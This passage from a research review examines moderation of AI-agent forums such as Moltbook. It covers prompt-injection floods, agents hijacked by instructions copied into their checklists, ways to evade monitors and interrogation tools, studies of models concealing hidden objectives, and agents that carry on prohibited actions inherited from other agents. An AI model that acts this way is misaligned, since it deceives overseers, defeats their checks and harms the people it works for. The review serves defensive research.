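Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, subject to public audits. They argue that a platform can judge whether accounts are authentic and independent without deciding what is true. They acknowledge that real grassroots movements come in bursts and are hard to distinguish from swarms, and they expect attackers to imitate such movements. They therefore see detection as a way to make campaigns more costly and riskier to run, since no detector will stop them all.

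### Signals that still help

Repeated commenting on the same posts can reveal that accounts are acting together, even when their text doesn't. Li found four Moltbook accounts that had written 131,399 comments, or 32% of the total. Comments from at least two of the four appeared on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them. Comments by the same account were less similar on average for these four (0.157) than for other accounts (0.258), so a search for matching text would probably have missed the connection.

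Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but doesn't calculate how often unrelated scripts would comment on the same post by chance. Scripts that comment on thousands of new posts a day are bound to do so often. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 12-second gap, because the accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post, and unrelated scripts with delays that long would probably arrive minutes apart. Common control is therefore likely, though Li acknowledges that the varied text could also mean there were several operators.

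A host looking for such groups should give more weight to unusual targets than to popular ones. Two agents repeatedly commenting on the same obscure posts is stronger evidence of coordination than two agents commenting on a post with 500 other commenters. The agent network in *MoltGraph* does the reverse, weighting each shared episode by log(1 + size), which gives about 1.8 for an episode with five agents and 6.2 for one with 500. The logarithm slows the growth in weight, but the larger episode still counts for more than three times as much.

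Even agents that often comment on the same obscure posts may be innocent. Mukherjee and colleagues found two agents that had both commented on 131 posts and replied to each other 260 times in total, which the researchers interpret as a long-running conversation. Two agents can form a very strong tie just by being talkative, so a moderator would want to know whether they are steering other agents towards something.

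Shared destinations help to identify accounts that act together. A scam has to send its victims to a website or a wallet, and a campaign for upvotes has to name the posts to promote. These targets can stay the same while the wording and timing vary. The host can also block a harmful link for everyone without first deciding who controls each account that posted it.

Accounts that share a link aren't necessarily under common control. In Zenity's experiment with a harmless tracked link, some agents republished versions of the content without further effort from the researchers. A moderator counting the accounts that spread it would have included those agents along with Zenity's own accounts. Some attacks also have no outside destination, as when an attacker posts a request for agents to reply with their passwords.

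Accounts can also coordinate their votes, which only the host can examine properly. Zenity estimates that a post needed about 1,100 upvotes in a short time to enter Moltbook's "Hot" feed, and considers this practically impossible without heavy coordination. Some posts stayed at the top of that feed for more than two weeks. If the same accounts voted for several of these posts soon after publication, that would be stronger evidence of coordination than a burst of comments under a single post.

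Common ownership is the most useful signal for distinguishing coordinated accounts from independent ones. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that one operator can use many agents to fake a consensus faster than anyone can verify who is behind it. If a host knows that 50 supportive comments came from one owner's agents, it can count them as one opinion without judging the owner's motives.

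Public information seldom reveals such fleets. In *MoltGraph*, no Twitter handle except the creator's was linked to more than four agents, although Wiz counted an average of 88 registered agents per owner. Many registered agents never post, which may explain part of the gap, but an owner can also use several handles. A host that wants to use ownership as evidence therefore needs reliable records of who runs each agent.

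## Verifying, limiting and banning accounts

Bans deter people on human platforms because it takes effort to replace an account, its audience and its contacts. This assumes that an account corresponds to one person, who can learn from the ban.

On Moltbook, an account is little more than an API key, a secret code that an agent's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can post under the account's name. The account keeps its reputation even if its owner changes the model behind it, rewrites the agent's instructions or gives the agent a new personality. After a ban, the owner can connect the same model, with the same memory and instructions, to a new account, losing only a name and some followers.

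Even when an agent runs an account, there is usually a person behind it who could be deterred. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes the researcher Michael Riegler, who believes that people instructed Moltbook's most prolific manipulators to behave as they did. A ban might discourage such people if new accounts were hard to get.

### A million accounts from one researcher

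It was very easy to get a new account on Moltbook and easy to steal an existing one. Wiz got into Moltbook's database with a key from the website's public code. The database included the API keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, so anyone who did the same could have taken over any account. Moltbook fixed the vulnerabilities in four rounds, the last about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

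Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner, based on 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners, is misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had his agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes them, as seems likely, the remaining accounts average about 29 per owner. Even 29 is probably too high for a typical owner, because software could register accounts that nobody ever claimed.

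Riegler and Gautam feared that the silent accounts, which made up most of Moltbook, were a dormant botnet that injected instructions could activate. That is unlikely for Nagli's million accounts, since presumably no agents read the forum for them. Unused accounts are a problem for moderators mainly because an abuser can switch to them after a ban.

*Form Without Function*, by contrast, concludes that Moltbook had no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 Twitter handles it found linked to agents had exactly one agent each. But Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each Twitter account to claim only one agent, so the finding may show only that owners followed the rule. One person could also claim several agents by using several Twitter accounts. The typical handle had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a biography, as one might expect if people opened accounts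 just to claim agents.

### Proving that a poster is a machine

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for software. In February 2026, Moltbook introduced a "reverse CAPTCHA" to keep people out. Before a post became public, the poster had to solve a maths problem written in garbled text, within a time limit better suited to a language model than a person.

People can get around the test by having a model solve the puzzle, much as bot operators get past ordinary CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them, a practice Rutgers describes. More importantly, the test doesn't distinguish honest agents from abusive ones, since both run on language models. At best it stops simple scripts that don't use a model.

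*Form Without Function* argues that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. It says the puzzle began on 25 February, although 60.3% of the posts it counted from the weeks before that date already had "verified" status. In the weeks after, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, which may have contributed to the increase.

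The same figures allow a more favourable reading. The total number of posts grew sharply, but the number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and their share fell to 27.6%. Around 90% of the additional posts were still pending. If pending posts stayed hidden, the test kept most of the surge away from readers. The paper doesn't give the spam rate among verified posts alone, which would be needed to settle which reading is right.

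### Proving that an owner is a person

Claw Times reported that Moltbook invalidated all existing API keys on 16 March, days after Meta bought the site. To get a new key, owners had to pass a human verification check and accept new terms, which made them responsible for their agents, according to a summary quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (Tsai, 2026).

This check comes closer to what a ban needs, but it only proves that a person is present. The same person may already have registered 50 other agents. In June, Moltbook's homepage showed about 207,000 human-verified agents among 2.9 million registered. If unverified agents can't post until someone verifies them, most of the spare accounts are now unusable.

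A reset also inconveniences honest owners, who may be slower to return than spammers. Moltbook had already reset all keys once, after the January breach. Li found that promotional content rose from 21% on 31 January to 28% after the restart, and inferred that owners with something to sell reconnected fastest. This is plausible, since hobbyists have less reason to hurry, but promotional content had already risen from 13% in the forum's first days and might have kept rising without a reset.

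### Does one account send most of the attacks?

Banning a single account could stop most prompt injections if that account sent most of them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, one malicious actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection that researchers observed on Moltbook. The claim comes from Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report*, whose abstract attributes 61% of "API injection attempts" and 86% of "manipulation content" to one actor.

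The full report shows that those categories were small. The 61% is 17 of 28 comments containing commands for Moltbook's programming interface, and the 86% is 18 of 21 matches for manipulative language. The report counts the 506 posts with injected instructions separately. The account that posted the most of these was a different one, thehackerman, with 60 posts, or about 12%. The sample therefore doesn't support the claim that one actor sent most of the injections.

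Riegler and Gautam's data ends on 31 January, the day thehackerman and a second account flooded Moltbook with 1,884 copies of a payload. The claim would probably have been true if the data had covered a few more hours and included the whole flood, because those two accounts would then have posted most of the injections in the sample.

Keane also reports that concentration depends on the sample. One account wrote 1,137 of the 4,209 injections (27%) in his first collection, but he gives its share of the larger collection as only 3.1%. That figure can't be right if the larger collection includes the first, as he says it does, because those 1,137 injections alone would be 8.2% of the 13,799 in the larger collection. The account's share still fell considerably if it posted little afterwards.

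*Form Without Function* attributes 20.5% of toxic, manipulative or malicious items to ten of 30,528 authors. Banning those ten would be worthwhile, but about four-fifths of the harmful items would remain. The items were labelled automatically and the labels are rough, so a person should check an account's posts before banning it.

A host should act quickly against the few accounts that dominate a flood, but should not expect this to stop the other senders. Attacks spread across many accounts may still come from one person, who could be running 100 accounts that send ten attacks each.

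### What each measure costs

A good measure costs an abuser much more than it costs an honest owner.

| Measure | Cost to an honest owner | Cost to an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Delays for busy agents | More accounts for the same number of posts |
| Fee or other cost per registration | A small payment or some work, usually once | The same cost again after every ban |
| Verified tie to an owner | Some effort and a risk to privacy | Borrowing or buying other people's identities |
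| Reputation | Little reach at first | Building up or stealing a good record |
| Suspension | Loss of access if the moderator is wrong | Loss of one account, which may be free to replace |

Rate limits work best when accounts also cost money or are limited per person. Suppose a forum allows each new account three posts on its first day and bans abusers by the end of that day. Posting 1,884 payloads would then take 628 accounts. If accounts are free, a script can register them all. If each costs a dollar, the campaign costs $628, while an honest owner with one agent pays $1. If the forum instead limits each verified person to five accounts, the abuser needs the identities of 126 people.

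The host's server also has to enforce the limit. On 31 January, Moltbook's instruction files limited each agent to 100 comments a day. Five days later, the four accounts that Li identified as a bot farm posted 118,199 comments in one day, nearly 300 times what the rule allowed. An honest agent may obey a limit it reads in a file, but a spammer's script will exceed it unless the server rejects the extra comments.

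*Form Without Function* concludes that hard limits work. Its main example is a cap that began on 8 February and limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. The cap can't explain all of this drop, because actions other than posts fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the 20 comments allowed. Agents also averaged 3.57 posts, more than the cap allowed. The number of new agents nearly tripled between the periods before and after the cap, and many of them may have only posted token commands.

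There is little evidence on what happens after a suspension. The four accounts in Li's study almost stopped commenting after 5 February. In the abstract, Li attributes this to action by Moltbook without saying what the action was. Two other accounts partly replaced them, posting about 15,000 comments, roughly a ninth of what the four had written. Li doesn't establish whether the same person ran them.

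Reputation could give account holders more to lose from a ban, but Moltbook's reputation score, called karma, is a poor basis for it. *Form Without Function* found that the account with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. The ten accounts with the largest number of harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One reason may be that agents rarely judged one another's posts, since voting wasn't a step in their regular instructions until March. A host could instead base reputation on its own records, such as how long an account has posted without a confirmed violation. But a good reputation also makes an account more attractive to steal, and the keys that Wiz found included those of Moltbook's most popular agents.

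### When the offending agent is a victim

Banning an account that breaks the rules can punish an owner who did nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that one of Moltbook's most alarming posts, about agents developing a secret channel, came from a person who had exploited a database flaw to post as someone else's agent.

A payload can also hijack an agent without anyone stealing its key. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that the hijack can become permanent because OpenClaw agents can edit their own heartbeat checklist. If an agent copies an instruction from a malicious post into that checklist, it will treat the instruction as its owner's from then on. A ban would stop the agent from spreading the payload on that forum, but the agent could still misuse its owner's files or accounts elsewhere.

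Quarantining a suspected victim and notifying its owner may therefore work better than banning it. The host would stop the agent from posting and, ideally, from reading new messages that could contain further payloads. The notice should go by email or another route that bypasses the agent, because a hijacked agent may not pass it on. It should identify the suspicious post and when the agent read it, so the owner knows what to look for.

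The remedy depends on how the hijacking happened. Replacing the API key locks out someone who stole it, but it doesn't remove a malicious instruction planted in the agent's checklist or memory. The owner has to delete it before the agent returns. Irregular recommends that, after repeated or severe violations, the platform running an agent should end its session safely, hand over unfinished tasks and report what happened. A forum can't do most of this, because the agent runs on the owner's machine, but it can report what happened.

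Spammers can also abuse quarantine by claiming that their agents were hijacked. The host can look for evidence of hijacking, such as a sudden change in behaviour shortly after the agent read a known payload. It could also restore access after a first incident but lengthen the quarantine after each later one, which would protect most victims without giving abusers unlimited second chances. An owner who repeatedly failed to secure an agent would eventually lose access too, even without meaning harm, because the agent would still endanger others.

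### Should owners have to identify themselves?

Notices and per-person limits both require the host to know something about owners. The main objection is that the host may not keep this information safe. Moltbook's database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, and Wiz also lists an exposed table called "identity_verifications", without describing its contents. Leaked legal names could do more damage than leaked email addresses, because agents sometimes reveal details of their owners' lives in posts. Mandatory identification would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who lack the required documents.

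Supporters can reply that an owner's privacy has to be weighed against the harm a hijacked or malicious agent can do to other people. That harm justifies some accountability, but not necessarily a database of names. To limit the number of agents per person, a host only needs to know whether two accounts have the same owner. An outside service could check each person once and give the host a code unique to that person on that forum. The host could then ban anyone who misuses the forum without learning who they are, and the service could forward notices to owners.

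This arrangement moves the privacy risk to the outside service, which may suffer a breach. It also does not prevent people from selling or lending their codes, though buying hundreds of them would cost an abuser far more than running a registration script.

A host could also require identification only from owners who want more than basic access. Anyone could run one agent anonymously under a strict posting limit, while owners who want several agents or a higher limit would have to verify their identity. Most hobbyists would then never need to identify themselves, but the host would still need a fee or other hurdle for each registration to stop one person from opening hundreds of anonymous accounts.

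## Questioning an agent about its intent

A host that is unsure about an agent can ask it questions before deciding what to do. Platforms for people can rarely do this, because moderators would have to interview thousands of users a day and wait hours for many of the replies. An agent can answer in seconds, and a program can ask the questions.

The questions are meant to reveal the agent's intent, here meaning the purpose set in its hidden instructions. According to *When Agents Talk*, owners on Moltbook set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules in text files that the host doesn't see. An agent that likes a cryptocurrency exchange and an agent with secret orders to advertise it can post the same recommendation, and a content classifier has to give both posts the same score. Human platforms have this problem too. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of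 abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between platform policies, which often consider what an author intended, and what detection models can do.

### How Bot-Mod works

Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Moltbook Moderation*, developed Bot-Mod, a program that questions an agent about something it has posted and estimates which of five intents the agent has. They based these intents on Moltbook posts, which a language model annotated and people then reviewed.

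| Intent | What the agent is trying to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Share knowledge or join the discussion for its own sake | Benign |
| Subtle promotion | Advertise something while appearing neutral | Malicious |
| Narrative pushing | Shift beliefs or actions for its own benefit | Malicious |
| Elicitation | Get other agents to reveal sensitive information | Malicious |
| Spam | Flood the community, often with irrelevant offers | Malicious |

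Bot-Mod starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each intent before asking any questions. A small language model, the moderator model, receives the message and the name of the community, and Bot-Mod records the probability the model assigns to each of the five labels. Bot-Mod then makes these probabilities much less extreme by raising each to the power 1/7.86 and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the model assigns one intent 99 times the probability of another, the prior makes it only about 1.8 times as likely. Al-Lawati and colleagues fitted the 7.86 to training data, and such a high value means that the model's original probabilities were far too extreme.

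Bot-Mod then asks up to three questions, each based on a different technique for interviewing people. One is an unexpected question about how the agent wrote its post, and another is a request for details that someone could check. In the third, Bot-Mod states a confident guess about the agent's goal and lets the agent correct it. Each technique has several variations, so an agent can't prepare for one fixed wording.

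Bot-Mod estimates how likely an agent with each of five intents would be to give a particular answer, not whether the answer is true. The moderator model's prompt describes it as an agent with a certain goal, such as steering people toward a product while sounding neutral, followed by the question and the questioned agent's actual answer. The model generates no text. Bot-Mod only reads the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, and repeats this for every intent. A lie can therefore count against the agent that tells it, if a covert advertiser would be more likely than an honest agent to phrase a denial that way.

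After the k-th answer, Bot-Mod updates the probability of each intent t:

P_k(t) ∝ P_{k−1}(t) × exp(β × [ℓ_k(t)/n_k − μ(t)])

P_{k−1}(t) is the probability of intent t before the answer. ℓ_k(t) is the logarithm of the answer's probability under that intent, and n_k is the answer's length in tokens, so ℓ_k(t)/n_k is an average per token. μ(t) is a baseline for the same question and intent. An answer is evidence for an intent only if its average, relative to the baseline, is higher under that intent than under the others. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

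The constant β is 15.4. Ordinary Bayesian updating would multiply the average by the answer's length, so a 150-token answer would count ten times as much as a 15-token one. Multiplying by β instead makes every answer count as if it were about 15 tokens long, so an agent can't decide the outcome with one long reply.

The table shows one update with invented numbers. The post recommends a wallet, and the agent's answer sounds slightly more like an advertiser's than an honest user's. The second column gives the term in square brackets in the formula.

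| Intent | Score minus baseline | Before | Multiplied by | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | −0.05 | 60% | 0.463 | 30.5% |
| Subtle promotion | +0.05 | 20% | 2.160 | 47.5% |
| Narrative pushing | 0 | 8% | 1 | 8.8% |
| Elicitation | 0 | 7% | 1 | 7.7% |
| Spam | 0 | 5% | 1 | 5.5% |

The combined probability of the four malicious intents rises from 40% to about 69%. Bot-Mod stops early if either this total or the probability of the benign intent reaches 98%, so here it would ask another question. Two more answers with the same scores would bring the malicious total to 90% and then 97%. After the third answer Bot-Mod stops anyway, flags the agent if the malicious total is at least 50%, and names the most probable malicious intent.

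### Tests on simulated Moltbook agents

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on simulated agents rather than on Moltbook. GPT-5 wrote hidden instructions for agents suited to particular Moltbook communities, such as an agent that secretly advertises wallets on a cryptocurrency forum. Malicious agents had instructions to conceal their aims. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) then played the agents, writing new posts and replying to real ones from Moltbook.

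The resulting dataset, Molt-Intent, has 1,890 test messages from seven communities that also supplied the training data. Another 2,196 come from six communities absent from the training data, including art, politics and travel. Slightly under half of the test messages are malicious.

The main measure is a composite F1 that combines two scores. F1_y measures whether Bot-Mod correctly separates malicious agents from benign ones, and F1_t measures whether it names the right intent for the malicious agents it catches:

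composite F1 = F1_y^0.7 × F1_t^0.3

Bot-Mod scored 0.736 in the familiar communities and 0.684 in the new ones. Without any questions, its prior alone scored 0.610 and 0.604.

The recall and false-positive rates show where the improvement came from. The table's approximate recall figures are calculated from the F1 scores and false-positive rates that Al-Lawati and colleagues report.

| Method | Recall, familiar | False positives, familiar | Recall, new | False positives, new |
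|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod's prior, no questions | about 53% | 6.6% | about 57% | 12.2% |
| AgentXposed | 47.3% | 23.9% | 47.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge model reading Bot-Mod's interviews | about 64% | 14.0% | about 70% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 67.2% | 9.1% | 58.3% | 7.0% |

In familiar communities, questioning caught many more malicious agents but also flagged more honest ones. In new communities, it caught about as many malicious agents as moderation without questioning and flagged far fewer honest ones.

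The judge in the table is the same moderator model, but it simply picks the intent that best fits the questions and answers. In new communities it caught more malicious agents than Bot-Mod but produced more than twice as many false positives. Al-Lawati and colleagues prefer Bot-Mod's balance because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed offender. A host whose readers have access to wallets and passwords might consider the missed offender worse.

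*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method, AgentXposed, which borrows from the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. A judge model rates an agent on six personality traits, asks it three questions and flags it if the ratings change too much. An honest agent's tone may also change under questioning, which could explain the many false positives. Xie and colleagues designed AgentXposed for agents working together on a task, where it also monitors their tool use, so the forum test left out some of the evidence it normally uses.

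Bot-Mod's false-positive rate depends heavily on the moderator model. The figures above are for Qwen3. Even after Al-Lawati and colleagues refitted the constants for each model, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 26.7% of the benign messages in familiar communities with Llama 3.1 as the moderator, and 34.7% with Mistral. A host would have to test its chosen model before relying on the published rates.

Bot-Mod most often mistook narrative pushing and elicitation for organic contributions, since both stay on topic. Elicitation agents' answers gave little useful evidence in familiar communities and were slightly misleading in new ones. Poor detection of elicitation is a serious weakness on a forum where agents may hold their owners' keys.

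Bot-Mod did better on a second dataset, SE-VSim, which simulates social engineering on LinkedIn. The attackers pose as recruiters, journalists or funding officers to extract personal, financial or technical information, and the benign agents play the same roles without the malicious goal. Al-Lawati and colleagues recreated the attackers and questioned them without refitting anything. Bot-Mod's F1 for separating malicious from benign was 0.867, compared with 0.795 for AgentXposed and 0.771 for the moderator model when it only read the messages.

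This is good evidence that the method works outside Moltbook's communities. It doesn't show that Bot-Mod can recognise new kinds of intent, because extracting information is already on its list of intents. The messages were probably easier to judge, since reading them without asking questions also worked better than on Molt-Intent.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested a simple form of evasion, in which malicious agents were told to appear benign when questioned. Bot-Mod's recall did not fall, while the judge model's did. An earlier version of Bot-Mod, which made up its own questions and had the moderator model vote on the intent, had mixed results. Evasion didn't help malicious agents that had written posts, because their denials conflicted with what they had posted. Comments contain less evidence, and F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.585 for comments by Qwen3 agents in familiar communities. Neither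 test involved agents that learn from repeated questioning.

### What the error rates mean on a forum

Malicious messages are much rarer on Moltbook than in these tests, so a larger share of Bot-Mod's flags would be wrong. *When Agents Talk* estimates that 1.48% of messages are malicious and 18.28% are harmful in any way. The table applies the results from familiar communities to 100,000 messages at each of these rates.

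| Share malicious | Malicious messages | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48% | 1,480 | about 990 | about 8,970 | 10% |
| 18.28% | 18,280 | about 12,280 | about 7,440 | 62% |

This is only an illustration, because the studies define their categories differently. For example, *When Agents Talk* counts insults as harmful, but Bot-Mod doesn't check for them. Subtle promotion is malicious by Bot-Mod's definition, but 10a Labs might have labelled much of it manipulative or benign.

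The 9.1% false-positive rate also combines very different rates for posts and comments. In familiar communities, it was 3.6% for posts and 14.6% for comments, with nearly the same recall. For posts alone, precision would be about 22% at the lower share of malicious messages and 81% at the higher one. Questioning helps most with comments because a comment alone gives little evidence of intent, but it also wrongly accuses honest agents more often over comments than over posts.

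Cost is another reason not to question everyone. Bot-Mod makes about 18 calls to the moderator model per message, mostly because it scores every answer under all five intents. Questioning the author of every post on a day with 43,000 posts would take about 770,000 calls, not counting comments. The agents' owners would also have to pay for nearly three answers per post. If the host only needs to know whether an agent is malicious, it can stop at 90% certainty instead of 98%, which cuts the cost by about a third without making that verdict less accurate.

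A host could save more by questioning only agents already suspected on other evidence. If 30% of the questioned messages were malicious, about three in four flags would be correct. Shared links or common ownership would be more useful for choosing these agents than a content classifier, which is a poor fit because Bot-Mod is meant for messages that look harmless.

The host could also leave uncertain cases to people. Bot-Mod reached 98% certainty within three questions on only about a fifth of the test messages, but it was right on 93% of those, compared with 77% of the rest in familiar communities and 73% in new ones. A host might automatically hold flagged posts in the first group and send other flagged posts to a human moderator. It would first need to check whether the 93% accuracy holds on its own traffic.

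### Will agents answer, and does honesty matter?

Questioning works only if the agent replies, and a forum has few ways to make it reply. An agent that wakes on a timer may answer too late to be useful. It would be better for the host to ask when the agent submits a post, while it is still running, and keep the post hidden until it answers. Moltbook already does this with a maths puzzle.

The method also assumes that the agent answering the questions is the one that wrote the post. A person could write the reply instead, just as people can get past Moltbook's puzzle. Refusing to answer is weak evidence of guilt, because a careful owner may have told the agent not to discuss its instructions with strangers. If forums train agents to explain themselves to moderators, scammers will have a reason to pose as moderators. Agents would need a reliable way to recognise real moderators, and the questions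 should never require passwords or details about the owner.

Simply asking agents about their orders is unlikely to work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its system prompt, such as getting a user's email address while tutoring them, and told it to keep the objective secret. When asked, the model always denied having a hidden objective, so the F1 for detecting one was 0. They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short examples, half of which showed it admitting a factual error. Afterwards it usually admitted the hidden objective too, and F1 rose to 0.98, but it still carried out the objective about as successfully as before. A forum host can't retrain the models behind its visitors' agents, but the companies that make those models could train them this way.

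Bot-Mod draws evidence from denials as well as confessions, so it doesn't need an agent to confess. But all its test agents got their malicious aims from prompts, and aims learned in training may be harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on models that were told to lie and on 13 models trained to hide something. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth still scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it reads the model's private reasoning, which a forum host can't see.

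These detectors work differently from Bot-Mod, so their failure doesn't prove that Bot-Mod would fail too. Most Moltbook owners probably set their agents' aims through text files, as in Bot-Mod's tests. An operator with more resources could instead train an open model to pursue a hidden aim, but Al-Lawati and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### Intents that aren't on the list

Bot-Mod can only choose among its five intents, so if an agent has a different aim, Bot-Mod will pick the closest one, which could be the benign one. The malicious posts in *When Agents Talk* include instructions to run commands on an owner's computer or route traffic through someone else's server, and Bot-Mod has no specific category for either. An agent that spreads such instructions might still sound enough like an advertiser for Bot-Mod to flag it, but Al-Lawati and colleagues have not tested this.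 They expect a content filter to remove openly malicious messages before they reach Bot-Mod, but such filters miss many payloads.

A host could add intents to the list, but each would need its own description and training examples, and would add to the work of scoring every answer. Discovering an agent's aim without a list is much harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent could chat with each model at length and then make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, but it bypassed the usual chat format, which a forum host can't do with someone else's agent. The investigator could also rewrite each model's system prompt, so a host asking three questions would probably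 do worse.

### Agents that don't know they are doing harm

Even a complete list of intents wouldn't solve the problem of hijacked agents. Suppose an agent with honest instructions reads a payload and republishes a malicious link. If a moderator asks why, the agent may sincerely answer that it was sharing a useful tool. Bot-Mod would probably decide that organic contribution best explains that answer and clear the agent, even though the link is dangerous. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that their division into benign and malicious doesn't cover agents that do harm despite benign instructions.

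The agent may not know why it posted the link. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) describes tests in which models learned from examples that a star marked the correct answer. When the star was next to a wrong answer, models sometimes chose it and then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case its explanation is wrong but not dishonest. They also found that models were better at judging whether another AI had lied than at reporting their own lies. A host should therefore give more weight to what an agent did than to its explanation.

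A moderator therefore has to judge the message and the agent separately. The host should remove a post that contains a harmful link, however innocent the agent's answers sound. The answers can still help the host decide whether to ban or quarantine the agent. The host could also ask the agent where it found the link, which Bot-Mod doesn't do. The reply might lead the host to the post that hijacked the agent. The host could check the reply against its own record of the posts the agent had fetched.

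## Senders and messages that change in response to moderation

When a host removes a post, the sender can reword it, open another account or wait a few hours and try again. A moderation tool that catches the first version may miss the second, which most published tests don't include.

A static test runs a detector on a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees whether each attempt got through and then tries a changed version. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve defences they tested, including injection detectors, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of those defences were very low.

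Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and a sender needs only one to get through. If each new version has an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one of n versions succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a filter has a recall of 90% and each attempt is independent, a sender's chance of getting at least one prohibited message through passes 50% at the seventh attempt and reaches 90% at the 22nd. Even with a recall of 99%, the chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A real sender may do better because it can learn from each failure instead of guessing again at random.

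In Liu's test of injection detectors, BinaryShield's paraphrase test and Bot-Mod's evasion test, no sender saw the results and tried again.

Failed attempts give the host an advantage because they leave a record. At 90% recall, a sender whose attempts are independent is rejected nine times on average before its first success, and an honest account would rarely be rejected that many times in a row. The record is useful only if the host can link the attempts to one sender, which depends on how hard accounts are to replace. If the host uses a publicly available detector, it may see no failed attempts, since senders can test messages on the detector privately.

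### People, models and relays

Rewriting an attack by hand is slow, and many attempts fail. A host can keep matching the old version until a new one works. Some senders don't rewrite anything, as in Moltbook's flood of 31 January, probably because nothing is stopping them.

With a language model, a sender can produce a separate version of a message for each reader with little work, perhaps mentioning something the reader recently posted. This suits replies and direct messages better than public posts, which every agent sees in the same form. Because the versions differ, each victim's report is also less useful for finding the other messages. Hosts may not face much of this yet, but forecasts of AI swarms assume that they will.

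A message can also change without anyone trying to evade moderation. Suppose an agent reads a forum post that recommends installing a tool, then writes only "install the tool first" in its notes for the next agent in its owner's workflow. A hash of the original post won't match the note. The apparent sender also changes from a stranger to another agent in the same workflow.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, cite two studies of how text changes as it passes through agent systems. One found that summaries and handoffs can keep the topic of a rule while weakening its force, so that "must" becomes "maybe". The other found that text with little authority can gain authority when software rebuilds the context that a model reads. If both effects occur in the same workflow, an agent could treat its owner's prohibition as optional and a suggestion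 from a stranger on a forum as an order. Wu and colleagues recommend recording who originally sent each piece of text and how far to trust it, which would at least let the last agent in the chain see where the order came from.

### An epidemic model of unsafe behaviour

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab compare the spread of unsafe behaviour among agents to an epidemic. One agent departs from its task, others read its output and adopt the same plan, and some of them pass it on. They call the first departure a "mutation", a term that does not refer here to rewording a message.

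In the simplest version of their model, the expected number of agents that each affected agent affects in turn is

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the number of agents an affected agent hands work to before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the unsafe plan. In an invented example, d is 3 and q is 0.4, so R₀ is 1.2. Because this is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading. If the host isolates affected agents sooner and d falls to 2, R₀ falls to 0.8. The outbreak then dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

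Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step with 20 simulated office and engineering jobs, such as paying suppliers, releasing software, and handling medical data. Each job gave the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, one for taking a prohibited action, and one for resolving the problem safely. A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals worked on each job until it was about to take the prohibited action. The researchers stopped it there, presented its work to a second model as that model's own history, and told the second model to continue. A protected log recorded what the second model did.

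For comparison, the same models received a legitimate version of each job and, separately, the harmful request by itself. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which each model carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate job | Harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
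| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

DeepSeek's results are the clearest evidence that inherited work is more dangerous than a plain request. In nine of the 20 jobs, it resisted the request but continued the harmful work, and it never did the reverse. Qwen obeyed so many of the direct requests that its results provide little evidence on this question. Each model attempted each job only once per condition, so the percentages are rough. A result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

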